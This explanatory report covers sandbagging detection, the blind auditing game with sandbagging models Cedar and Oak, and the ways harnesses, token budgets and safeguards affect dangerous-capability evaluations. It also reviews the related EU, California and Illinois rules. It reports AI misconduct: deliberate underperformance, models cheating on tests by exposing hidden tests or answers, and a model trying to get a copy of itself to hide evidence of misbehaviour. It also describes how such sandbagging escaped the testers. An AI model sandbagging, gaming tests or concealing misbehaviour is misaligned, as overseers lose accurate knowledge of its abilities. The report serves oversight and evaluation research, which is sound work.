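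Dyer and colleagues calculated the agent's best policy. With a lenient threshold of 1,000 points, the agent takes the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then mostly holds back. With a threshold of 200, it has to hold back much sooner.

Their test compares how well two explanations fit the whole series of scores:

likelihood ratio = P(scores | the agent is incapable) / P(scores | the agent is sandbagging)

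A high ratio favours inability. Under the lenient threshold, an incapable agent, which always takes the least dangerous action, has a 0.01 probability of getting the top score of 90 as its first score. For a sandbagging agent that hasn't started to hold back, the probability is 0.75, so a first score of 90 favours sandbagging by 75 to 1. A first score of 0 has a probability of 0.95 for the incapable agent and 0.01 for the sandbagging agent, so it favours inability by 95 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all the scores gives the ratio for the series.

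Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of each kind. The test separated them almost perfectly with a threshold of 500, but it could become almost useless with the strictest threshold, 100. At that threshold, an agent with enough to gain from release holds back from the start, so its scores look like those of an incapable agent. No statistical method can separate two agents that produce the same scores with the same probabilities.

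The test also needs information that an evaluator of a real model would lack, such as how often a capable model produces each score and how much it stands to gain from release. An honest model of middling ability fits neither explanation. Still, the simulation supports not telling a model how strict the threshold is or how long it will run unsupervised if it passes.

### Models trained to underperform

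Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested detection methods on password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. If such a model gets 50% of its answers right without the password and 80% with it, the lower score understates its ability by at least 30 percentage points. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), used these models to test whether evaluators could recover hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* summarises their results as showing that a short round of training on a few examples effectively restored the hidden performance.

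It is easier to recover an ability you hid yourself than to judge an unfamiliar model, so the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test. One team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and the other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest. A second team of three or four had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how any of them had been trained. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe.

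A referee enforced the rules. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it, and each honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. To win, the testers had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%, and support their estimates with evidence the referee could follow.

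In a trial game with simpler models, the testers had 40 person-hours. They caught one of two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and accused none of the honest ones. In the final game, the team that prepared the models tried harder to mislead the testers. The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

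| Model | What it was | Testers' probability of sandbagging, before training | Testers' probability of sandbagging, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before training any models, the testers classified only Oak correctly. They accused all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar. With training, they got Cedar and Maple right but changed their minds about Oak, so they finished with two out of five correct, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

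The exact scores shouldn't carry too much weight. Coin flips would get at most one of five models right about 19% of the time. The winning rules also rewarded extreme answers, which probably pushed up the probabilities the testers stated. But the testers had 160 person-hours, far more than many outside evaluators could spend on five models, and the model they trusted most was still one that was hiding its abilities.

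### Why the testers accused honest models

The testers looked for implausible mistakes in the models' answers, partly by having other AI models read the transcripts. In the trial game, this had exposed some obviously intentional errors. In the final game, Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary, while some of the honest models had harmless habits that looked strange. Maple, for instance, sometimes switched languages while working on a problem. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious, on the grounds that a score so close to 50% might have been chosen to avoid attention.

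The testers had a weak model that they knew to be honest for comparison. Yew was a copy of that model, padded to look larger. Because they expected more from a larger model, they mistook Yew's repeating of failed commands for a sign of sandbagging. An investigator who has already decided how well a power plant or a nurse should perform can make the same mistake.

Most of the accusations came from trying different prompts. The testers reasoned that if a prompt made a model much better, the model must have been holding back. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. But unrelated prompts sometimes improved honest models too, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew across the prompts. Oak's 8-point improvement on the hacking challenges led the testers to the right task, but they gave a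 higher probability, 92%, to the false claim that it was sandbagging on reasoning puzzles.

### Looking inside the model

The testers came closer to the truth when they examined the models' internal activity. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to distinguish a model's internal state when it played an honest character from its state when it played a dishonest one. The probes indicated deception on many of Cedar's tasks, but the testers didn't trust them enough to act on this. They had some reason for doubt, because harmless verbal habits in Baobab also set the probes off. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, which the testers discovered when they instructed it to do badly and the readings didn't change.

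An older method is to add a little random noise to the numbers that make up a model. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that this tends to make an honest model worse but sometimes makes a sandbagging one better. Noise can probably do more damage to whatever makes the model hold back than to the underlying skill. After the game, the researchers tried this on Cedar and Oak. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise, and the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. The difference is small, and picking the best of several noisy results will push the ratio above 1 by luck alone. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that the researchers had merely told to underperform, so success with those models is weak evidence that the method works on models trained to underperform.

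In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried a more targeted disturbance. A large language model has thousands of attention heads, components that pass information between different parts of a text. The researchers gave four models 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the output of every head just before the answer and grouped the heads whose outputs tended to vary together from question to question.

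When the models were underperforming, the links within these groups weakened. This happened in all four models and with each of four methods of forming the groups. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This restored more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of heads at random, and accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

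The result is weaker than sixteen out of sixteen comparisons suggests, because the four grouping methods used the same recordings and there were only four models. The change is also small. In one case the links fell by 0.31 percentage points, while rewording the honest instructions changed them by up to 0.24. A bigger difficulty for an investigator is that finding the right heads required recordings of the same model both trying and not trying. An investigator can get both from a model that underperforms when instructed to, but wouldn't know which recordings were which if the model held back of its own accord.

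### What one demonstration restored

In the last 80 hours of the auditing game, the testers used a much blunter method. For a given task, they took one transcript of another model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly. They trained the suspect model on that transcript repeatedly, then gave it the whole set of problems again. They used only one example because they expected that to bring out a hidden ability without teaching an honest model much.

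One correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, on that task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and they rose most on the tasks where it had been hiding the most ability. The testers ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, so they came to doubt their correct suspicion that it was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

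Some honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the testers continued to accuse it of failing deliberately. The weak model used for comparison gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. That score measures memory of one game, which an investigator could mistake for hidden skill.

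The demonstration also had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one kind of problem usually improved it on others, because it was sandbagging on many kinds. Oak was sandbagging only on hacking challenges, and training it on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking. The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had recovered hidden abilities in some earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game*. Here it recovered none, and the models got worse on most tasks.

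### Why removing underperformance is easier than proving it

The rules of the game counted a model as sandbagging if it deliberately scored at least 10 points below its ability. Training on one demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by the same amount. A 10-point gain therefore can't show that a model was sandbagging, though it does show that the original score was too low. The reason for the low score doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, because training that works removes both ordinary under-elicitation and deliberate failure.

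Proof requires more, because an investigator has to rule out innocent explanations, and even a large gain may not do that. Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so much of the improvement on the hacking challenges may have had nothing to do with sandbagging. An investigator who accused Oak's developer of hiding 35 points would have correctly identified the sandbagging but probably overstated its effect.

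The researchers therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on demonstrations of the task being tested, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, where the higher estimate is the cautious one. It wouldn't work as well for deciding whether a model is good enough to help doctors, because the model used with patients wouldn't have had that training. In both cases the test should include problems that a model can't solve by copying the demonstrations.

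Detecting deliberate failure still matters because training can't draw out every ability. For some tasks, such as open-ended scientific research, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration. Evaluators could then let the model make many attempts and reward the good ones, but that works only if good attempts occur and someone can recognise them. A model that holds back consistently might never produce one. It might also do well whenever it seems to be in training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. An investigator who knows that a model has been sandbagging on hacking has good reason to distrust its low score on a research task that nobody can demonstrate, but one who knows only that training raised the hacking score does not.

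The success with Cedar and Oak may also not carry over to models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The researchers trained both models directly to sandbag, starting from the same original model, and that habit may be easier to remove than one that serves a goal. But a model that has to work out when to hold back may do some of that reasoning in writing, where people can read it. Cedar and Oak didn't need to work this out, so the game couldn't test whether reading a model's reasoning would have revealed the sandbagging.

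## Checking an AI developer's claim that its model cannot do something

When a developer says its model can't plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, outsiders usually know only that the model failed some test. They can check the claim by removing each likely cause of a low score, repeating the test, and seeing how far the score rises.

### Why a developer might prefer a low score

Developers mostly want high scores because they help sell models. OpenAI's launch page for its model GPT-6 Astra advertises 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

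A developer whose model scores high on a dangerous capability may have to add costly safeguards or delay the release. A low score can also reduce the testing required. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in the EU's Code of Practice, a model that counts as "similarly safe" to an older, accepted one doesn't need an independent outside evaluation. One condition is that it scores no higher than the older model on the relevant benchmarks, so a developer that understates its model's scores could avoid the test most likely to reveal the understatement.

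Both motives can apply to the same skill. Customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, and a criminal could use the same model to break into someone else's. An investigator should therefore read the sales page alongside the safety report. If the sales page reports a very high score on a hacking benchmark and the safety report gives a low score on a similar test, the difference may come from how the developer ran the tests.

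There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately lowering a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. The models known to have been trained to underperform are researchers' test models. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have had enough access to discover one. Under-elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, is well documented and can happen without intent. It is therefore a more likely explanation for a low score than deliberate understatement, unless someone finds evidence that the developer intended it.

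### Stating the claim and the threshold

The investigator first needs a claim precise enough to be proved false. "The model can't carry out cyberattacks" is too vague. A better claim is that the model, given standard hacking tools and 100 million tokens, completes a particular 32-step attack in fewer than one attempt in ten. (Tokens are the fragments of words a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of computing time.) The investigator should also ask what threshold the developer compared the result with, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the score.

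The claim has to specify what counts as success, too. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended enormously on how METR scored such attempts:

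| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This rule suits a claim about writing software, because a model that steals the answer hasn't written the program. It suits a claim about hacking less well, because breaking into the test environment is itself a kind of hacking. The rule can also understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. An investigator should settle the scoring rule in advance and ask to see the results under the alternatives.

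METR still concluded that Sol didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside tester relied partly on the developer's figures to answer the question that mattered most.

### Removing refusals and filters

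Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they may add a separate filter that blocks suspicious questions or answers. If testers leave these safeguards on, they measure the safeguards along with the model's ability. A model that could solve half the tasks, but refuses or gets blocked on two out of five of those, would score only 30%.

A claim that a model *can't* do something needs a test without safeguards, since anyone who steals the model can remove them. Evaluation teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model if one exists. If the claim is that the model *won't* do something, the safeguards should stay on while a skilled person tries to defeat them with attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The European Commission's code calls for both kinds of test.

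OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a version METR calls "railfree", presumably because it lacked the usual guardrails. A tester can compare the two on harmless tasks, such as ordinary programming, where refusals shouldn't matter. If the unguarded version does much worse there, removing the safeguards may have damaged it, and that version's failures on dangerous tasks would be poor evidence about the released model.

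The tester also needs a recent version. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Anyone who had tested only the earlier version could have honestly reported that it couldn't complete both.

### Supplying tools and a good harness

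A poor harness can hide most of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's search for the cause.

They found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes, and once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then switched on two settings already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced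 about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had chosen a plain harness so that it could compare models from different companies, not to make Sol look bad. OpenAI found the problem because a low score on a well-known benchmark gave its staff a reason to look. A low score on a weapons test gives them much less reason, which is probably a bigger danger than fraud. A developer can fix every test that makes its model look weak except those where a low score is convenient, even if nobody decides to cheat. An investigator could ask the developer for a list of the harness bugs it has fixed and check whether the dangerous-capability tests received as much attention as the rest.

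ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter harness: score and cost |
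|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

OpenAI and the press quoted the best figure in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. At the same level of effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 to 80 points. The higher-scoring harness also cost less at every level, so a tester couldn't blame a result like the Standard one on a lack of money. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which suggests that testers should try several settings rather than assume that more effort always helps.

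ARC Prize publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a claim that a model can't do something, the higher result is what matters, since a paying customer can use those features.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

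Tools can matter as much as memory. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model built a route finder, added rules for combat and wrote a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no comparable help. Testers should measure this combined performance when checking whether somebody could misuse a model, because that person will also be able to let the model run code.

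The EU code calls for developers to test a model with the tools it will have in normal use, so an investigator can begin by checking whether the developer's safety tests used a weaker harness than its products. Any gap would be hard to justify, because the developer already had the better harness.

### Raising the computing time until scores level off

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task scores the same as one that could never have finished it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much this matters by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

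| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
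| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The 11.7-point gain in mathematics is a rough figure, because the test covered only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget there rose by only 37%. If scores kept rising at that rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points. But on HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

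To judge whether a score has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here B is the largest budget tested, y is the score at a given budget, and g is the rate of improvement in points per tenfold increase in budget. Growth counts as weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 41% with 10 million, g is about 3.3, so the score is still rising. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget tested, as were all ten models that AISI had tested on a set of short hacking tasks.

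A flat curve doesn't always mean the model has reached its limit. A step cap or timeout can stop every run at the same point, so the investigator should check what ended the failed runs.

Finding a model's limit on hacking tasks quickly becomes expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about 13, and adding another 13 takes a billion tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. Raising the budget took no special technical skill, so anyone with enough money could do the same to misuse the model.

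Tests with small token budgets are especially misleading about long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs for it, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about 2 hours long when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks about 14 hours long when given 50 million.

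AISI itself had been using the lower budget. It explains that without the cap, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a time horizon, and that the cap lets it compare models. This is a legitimate reason, and AISI openly states that the cap understates what models can do. But anyone who took 2 hours as the models' actual limit would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period it covers. This could be consistent with AISI's results. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, each extra token adds less than the one before, and a plateau could lie beyond the largest budget AISI tried. The HealthBench result shows that some plateaus come early. An investigator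 can't assume either pattern and should ask for the whole curve of score against tokens on the task in question. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The tester also decides whether to tell the model that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, whereas somebody trying to make a dangerous chemical may not know for weeks. The test should give the model whatever feedback someone misusing it could realistically supply.

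Some developers already report such choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published methods with the EU code. The methods it lists include using flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a question about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### Training on a few examples

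Better prompts and larger budgets may not reveal an ability that a model has learned to withhold, but in the auditing game one worked example was enough to do so. If testers don't provide a worked example, deliberate failure can still lower the model's score, as can ordinary problems such as the model not knowing what form the answer should take.

Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model, because that requires permission to change it. The access METR lists for Sol doesn't include any way to train it. The EU code mentions fine-tuning only as one example of good elicitation, so a developer could argue that it had done enough by other means.

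A tester without training access could send the developer a few worked examples and ask for a version of the model trained on them. The tester should choose the examples, because a developer that wanted a low score could pick ones that teach the model nothing useful. The tester should also withhold the test problems until training is finished, or the developer could train the model to fail them.

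### Comparing with what outsiders later achieve

Once a model is on sale, many people try to get more out of it, and some will beat the developer's figure. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official 30.16%. Because a high score helps the vendor advertise its product, an investigator would want someone independent to repeat the test on games the vendor hadn't seen before relying on the result.

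Even a confirmed result wouldn't show that the original tester was careless or dishonest. The investigator has to find out whether the better method existed at the time. In Sol's case it did, because OpenAI was already using both settings in its products. If somebody invents the method a year later, or tokens become cheap enough for anyone to afford a huge budget, the old figure is only out of date. A developer can prepare for this by dating its claim and promising to repeat the test.

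Comparing a model with its predecessor is less informative. AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, despite doing better on average. A drop on one dangerous task is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. A model that improved at almost everything except the dangerous tasks would deserve a much closer look.

Outsiders can't run this kind of check on a model that the developer uses only internally, and with a released model, the check may come after the harm has occurred. It works best as a test of the developer's methods. If outsiders easily got better results from the last two models than the developer declared, regulators have good reason to distrust its figure for the next one.

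### What outside testers need

Outside testers need more than ordinary user access to the model. The EU code says that evaluation teams should have, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, information about its training data and the results of earlier tests. They should also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Testers who can't afford to raise the token budget will produce a low score that appears to support the developer's claim, even if the model could do better with more tokens.

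The tests also need protection, because outside evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could read their questions. The code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of these tests without the evaluators' express permission.

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

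METR had less freedom to publish, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

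The warning is justified even if OpenAI behaved perfectly, because readers see only the reports that developers approve. If a few developers blocked unwelcome reports, the published ones would be more reassuring than the full set. Testers could at least insist on the right to announce that a test took place and that the developer blocked publication of the result.

Outside evaluators can't answer some questions by testing a finished model. METR found Sol's faults partly reassuring because they were obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. If a later model showed far fewer, it might have improved or learned to hide them, and METR thinks only deep access to the developer's internal systems could settle which. Developer sandbagging is also hard to detect from outside, because the training records and unreported test runs are inside the company. An evaluator working there could examine them, but would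 still need the right to report what they contain.

### What the law requires

The EU code has the most detailed rules on testing, though developers can choose other ways of complying with the AI Act, the law behind it. Besides setting standards for elicitation, the code calls for independent outside evaluators, who have a good chance of catching a weak harness or a small budget. Developers can go without these evaluators if the model is "similarly safe" or if they can't find qualified ones, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account, but it decides how much that uncertainty matters.

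The European Commission's enforcement powers, which apply from 2 August 2026, also include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). With access, officials could repeat a suspicious test using a better harness and more tokens, which would reveal whether the original result was too low, whatever the cause. They would need skilled staff to do this. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and pay well above normal government salaries.

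California's SB 53 regulates what developers say about their tests. It took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law would clearly cover a developer that knew its model could help with a weapon and reported that it couldn't.

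Under-elicitation is harder to catch this way. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that stopped testing early might sincerely believe its low score, and whether that belief was reasonable may depend on what competent testers knew at the time. AISI and OpenAI have both now published large effects from token budgets and harness settings, so a developer that ignored them would have a weaker defence today than a few years ago.

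SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. They may be the best source of evidence about intent, because training a model to fail a regulator's test would probably involve several people and leave messages and training records. But a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes to the bill, and a contractor who ran the tests might know how little effort went into them. Whistleblowers also can't report an ability that nobody in the company has noticed, so they are less useful when the model itself is sandbagging.

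Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, obliges developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that this applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the audits don't begin until January 2028. The act also strengthens internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

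A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but it doesn't retest the model. If the framework commits the developer to raising the token budget until scores level off, an auditor can check the test records to see whether it did. If the framework requires only "appropriate testing", a developer could pass the audit with a poor harness and a tiny token budget. The investigator should read the framework before relying on a clean audit.

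The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins. California legislators cut the maximum there from $10 million to $1 million. The fine alone wouldn't deter a developer that expected to lose more from a month's delay. The risk of losing customers, or of losing access to the European market through a recall, is probably a stronger reason to report accurately.

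## How a system can find its own limits while it runs

Outside testers have to obtain access, arrange a time and hope that nobody has prepared for the test. They could avoid much of this if the system measured its own limit during ordinary work, as some computer chips, networks and power lines already do. Most other systems can't do this because they never get near their limits.

### Records that stop at a cap

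Suppose a machine's operators never let its load go above 80. It has completed 300 runs at 80 without failing, and somebody wants to know whether it could run at 100.

If the machine fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 0.01 that is about 5%, and it gets smaller as p rises, so the failure rate at 80 is probably below 1%. (For a quick estimate of this bound, divide 3 by the number of runs without failure. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs.)

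None of the 300 runs is direct evidence about 100. Estimating the failure rate there takes a model of how failure grows with load, and very different models fit the same record:

| Assumption | Failure rate at 80 | Failure rate at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Load makes no difference | Up to 1% | Up to 1% |
| The rate doubles with every 5 units of load | Up to 1% | Up to 16% |
| A part breaks at a load of 90 | Near zero | 100% |

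A very cautious operator can have an excellent safety record and still know almost nothing about where the limit is. Another thousand runs at 80 without a failure would lower the 1% and the 16%, but wouldn't help to choose between the three rows. A few failures would be more useful, because comparing the failure rates at 60 and 80 would at least show how fast the rate was rising.

### What a system needs to find its limit

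The system needs a warning sign before any harm occurs, such as the bending that usually comes before a steel bar breaks. A glass rod snaps without one. The system must also be allowed to approach the limit, which a machine capped at 80 is not. Recovery has to be easy, since any search for a limit will sometimes overshoot it. The limit also has to stay roughly the same between probes, or the answer will be out of date before anybody can use it.

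Four methods meet these conditions to different degrees. Razor adjusts a processor's voltage, congestion control sets how fast computers send data over the internet, dynamic line rating updates the limits of power lines, and SafeOpt chooses which machine settings to try next.

| Method | Warning sign | Recovery after going too far | How fast the limit moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | A result that arrives late | A few clock cycles | Within milliseconds, when the program changes |
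| Congestion control | A lost packet of data | Send the packet again | Within a second, when other traffic changes |
| Dynamic line rating | A hot or sagging line | Reduce the current, if there is time | Within minutes, when the wind changes |
| SafeOpt | An estimate close to the ceiling | None, so the method tries to avoid overshooting | Normally assumed not to move |

### Lowering a chip's voltage until it makes errors

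A processor uses less energy at a lower voltage, but its circuits also get slower. If a result arrives after the chip's clock tick, the chip stores a wrong value and keeps calculating with it. Manufacturers normally prevent this by supplying enough voltage for a slow chip on a hot day. Razor is instead a technique for finding how little voltage each chip needs. Das, Roberts and colleagues built Razor into a 64-bit processor and tested 33 chips (*A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, 2006).

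If a result might be late, the chip stores it twice, once at the tick of the clock and again about half a cycle later. If the two values differ, the result was late, so the chip replaces the first value with the second, cancels the work that followed from the wrong value and restarts from the next instruction. A controller counts these errors and adjusts the voltage by about 2 millivolts a thousand times a second, lowering it if there are fewer errors than one in a thousand clock cycles and raising it if there are more. Only 207 of the chip's 2,801 storage cells needed the second copy, and the additions to the chip used less than 3% of its power.

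Without Razor, every chip would have had to run at 2.04 volts. The slowest of the 33 made its first errors at 1.76 volts, and Das and colleagues added 0.10 volts for heat and 0.18 for dips in the power supply. They then compared this worst-case setting with what two of the chips needed at 120 megahertz:

| | Chip 1 (typical) | Chip 2 (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage at the first errors | 1.63 V | 1.74 V |
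| Power at 2.04 V | 160.5 mW | 162.8 mW |
| Power at the first errors | 104.5 mW | 119.4 mW |
| Power at one error per 1,000 cycles | 89.7 mW | 99.6 mW |
| Total saving | 44% | 39% |

Most of the saving comes from removing the unused margin. Energy use rises with the square of the voltage, so taking chip 1 from 2.04 to 1.63 volts should cut it by 1 − (1.63/2.04)², or about 36%. The measured saving was 35%. The rest comes from running the chip slightly past its limit. When errors first appear, about one cycle in 100 million goes wrong, and even at one in a thousand, correcting them adds almost no overhead. At still lower voltages, errors multiply so quickly that correcting them soon uses more energy than the lower voltage saves.

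The average saving over all 33 chips was about 50%, but that is measured against a very cautious setting. A chip that actually ran hot would save less. So would one whose manufacturer had already measured it and set its voltage individually, since about a quarter of chip 1's saving came from no longer allowing for slower chips. The figures also leave out the energy used by the external voltage regulator. *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction* (Bull, Das and colleagues, 2011) later applied Razor to an ARM processor, a type common in phones.

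A chip's limit depends on what it is doing. Das and colleagues ran a program that alternated between easy and hard stretches, which needed averages of 1.59 and 1.72 volts respectively. When a hard stretch began, about 15% of cycles had errors. Raising the voltage by 2 millivolts per millisecond, the controller would need about 60 milliseconds to reach the higher level. The chip could tolerate the delay because it corrected the errors as they occurred.

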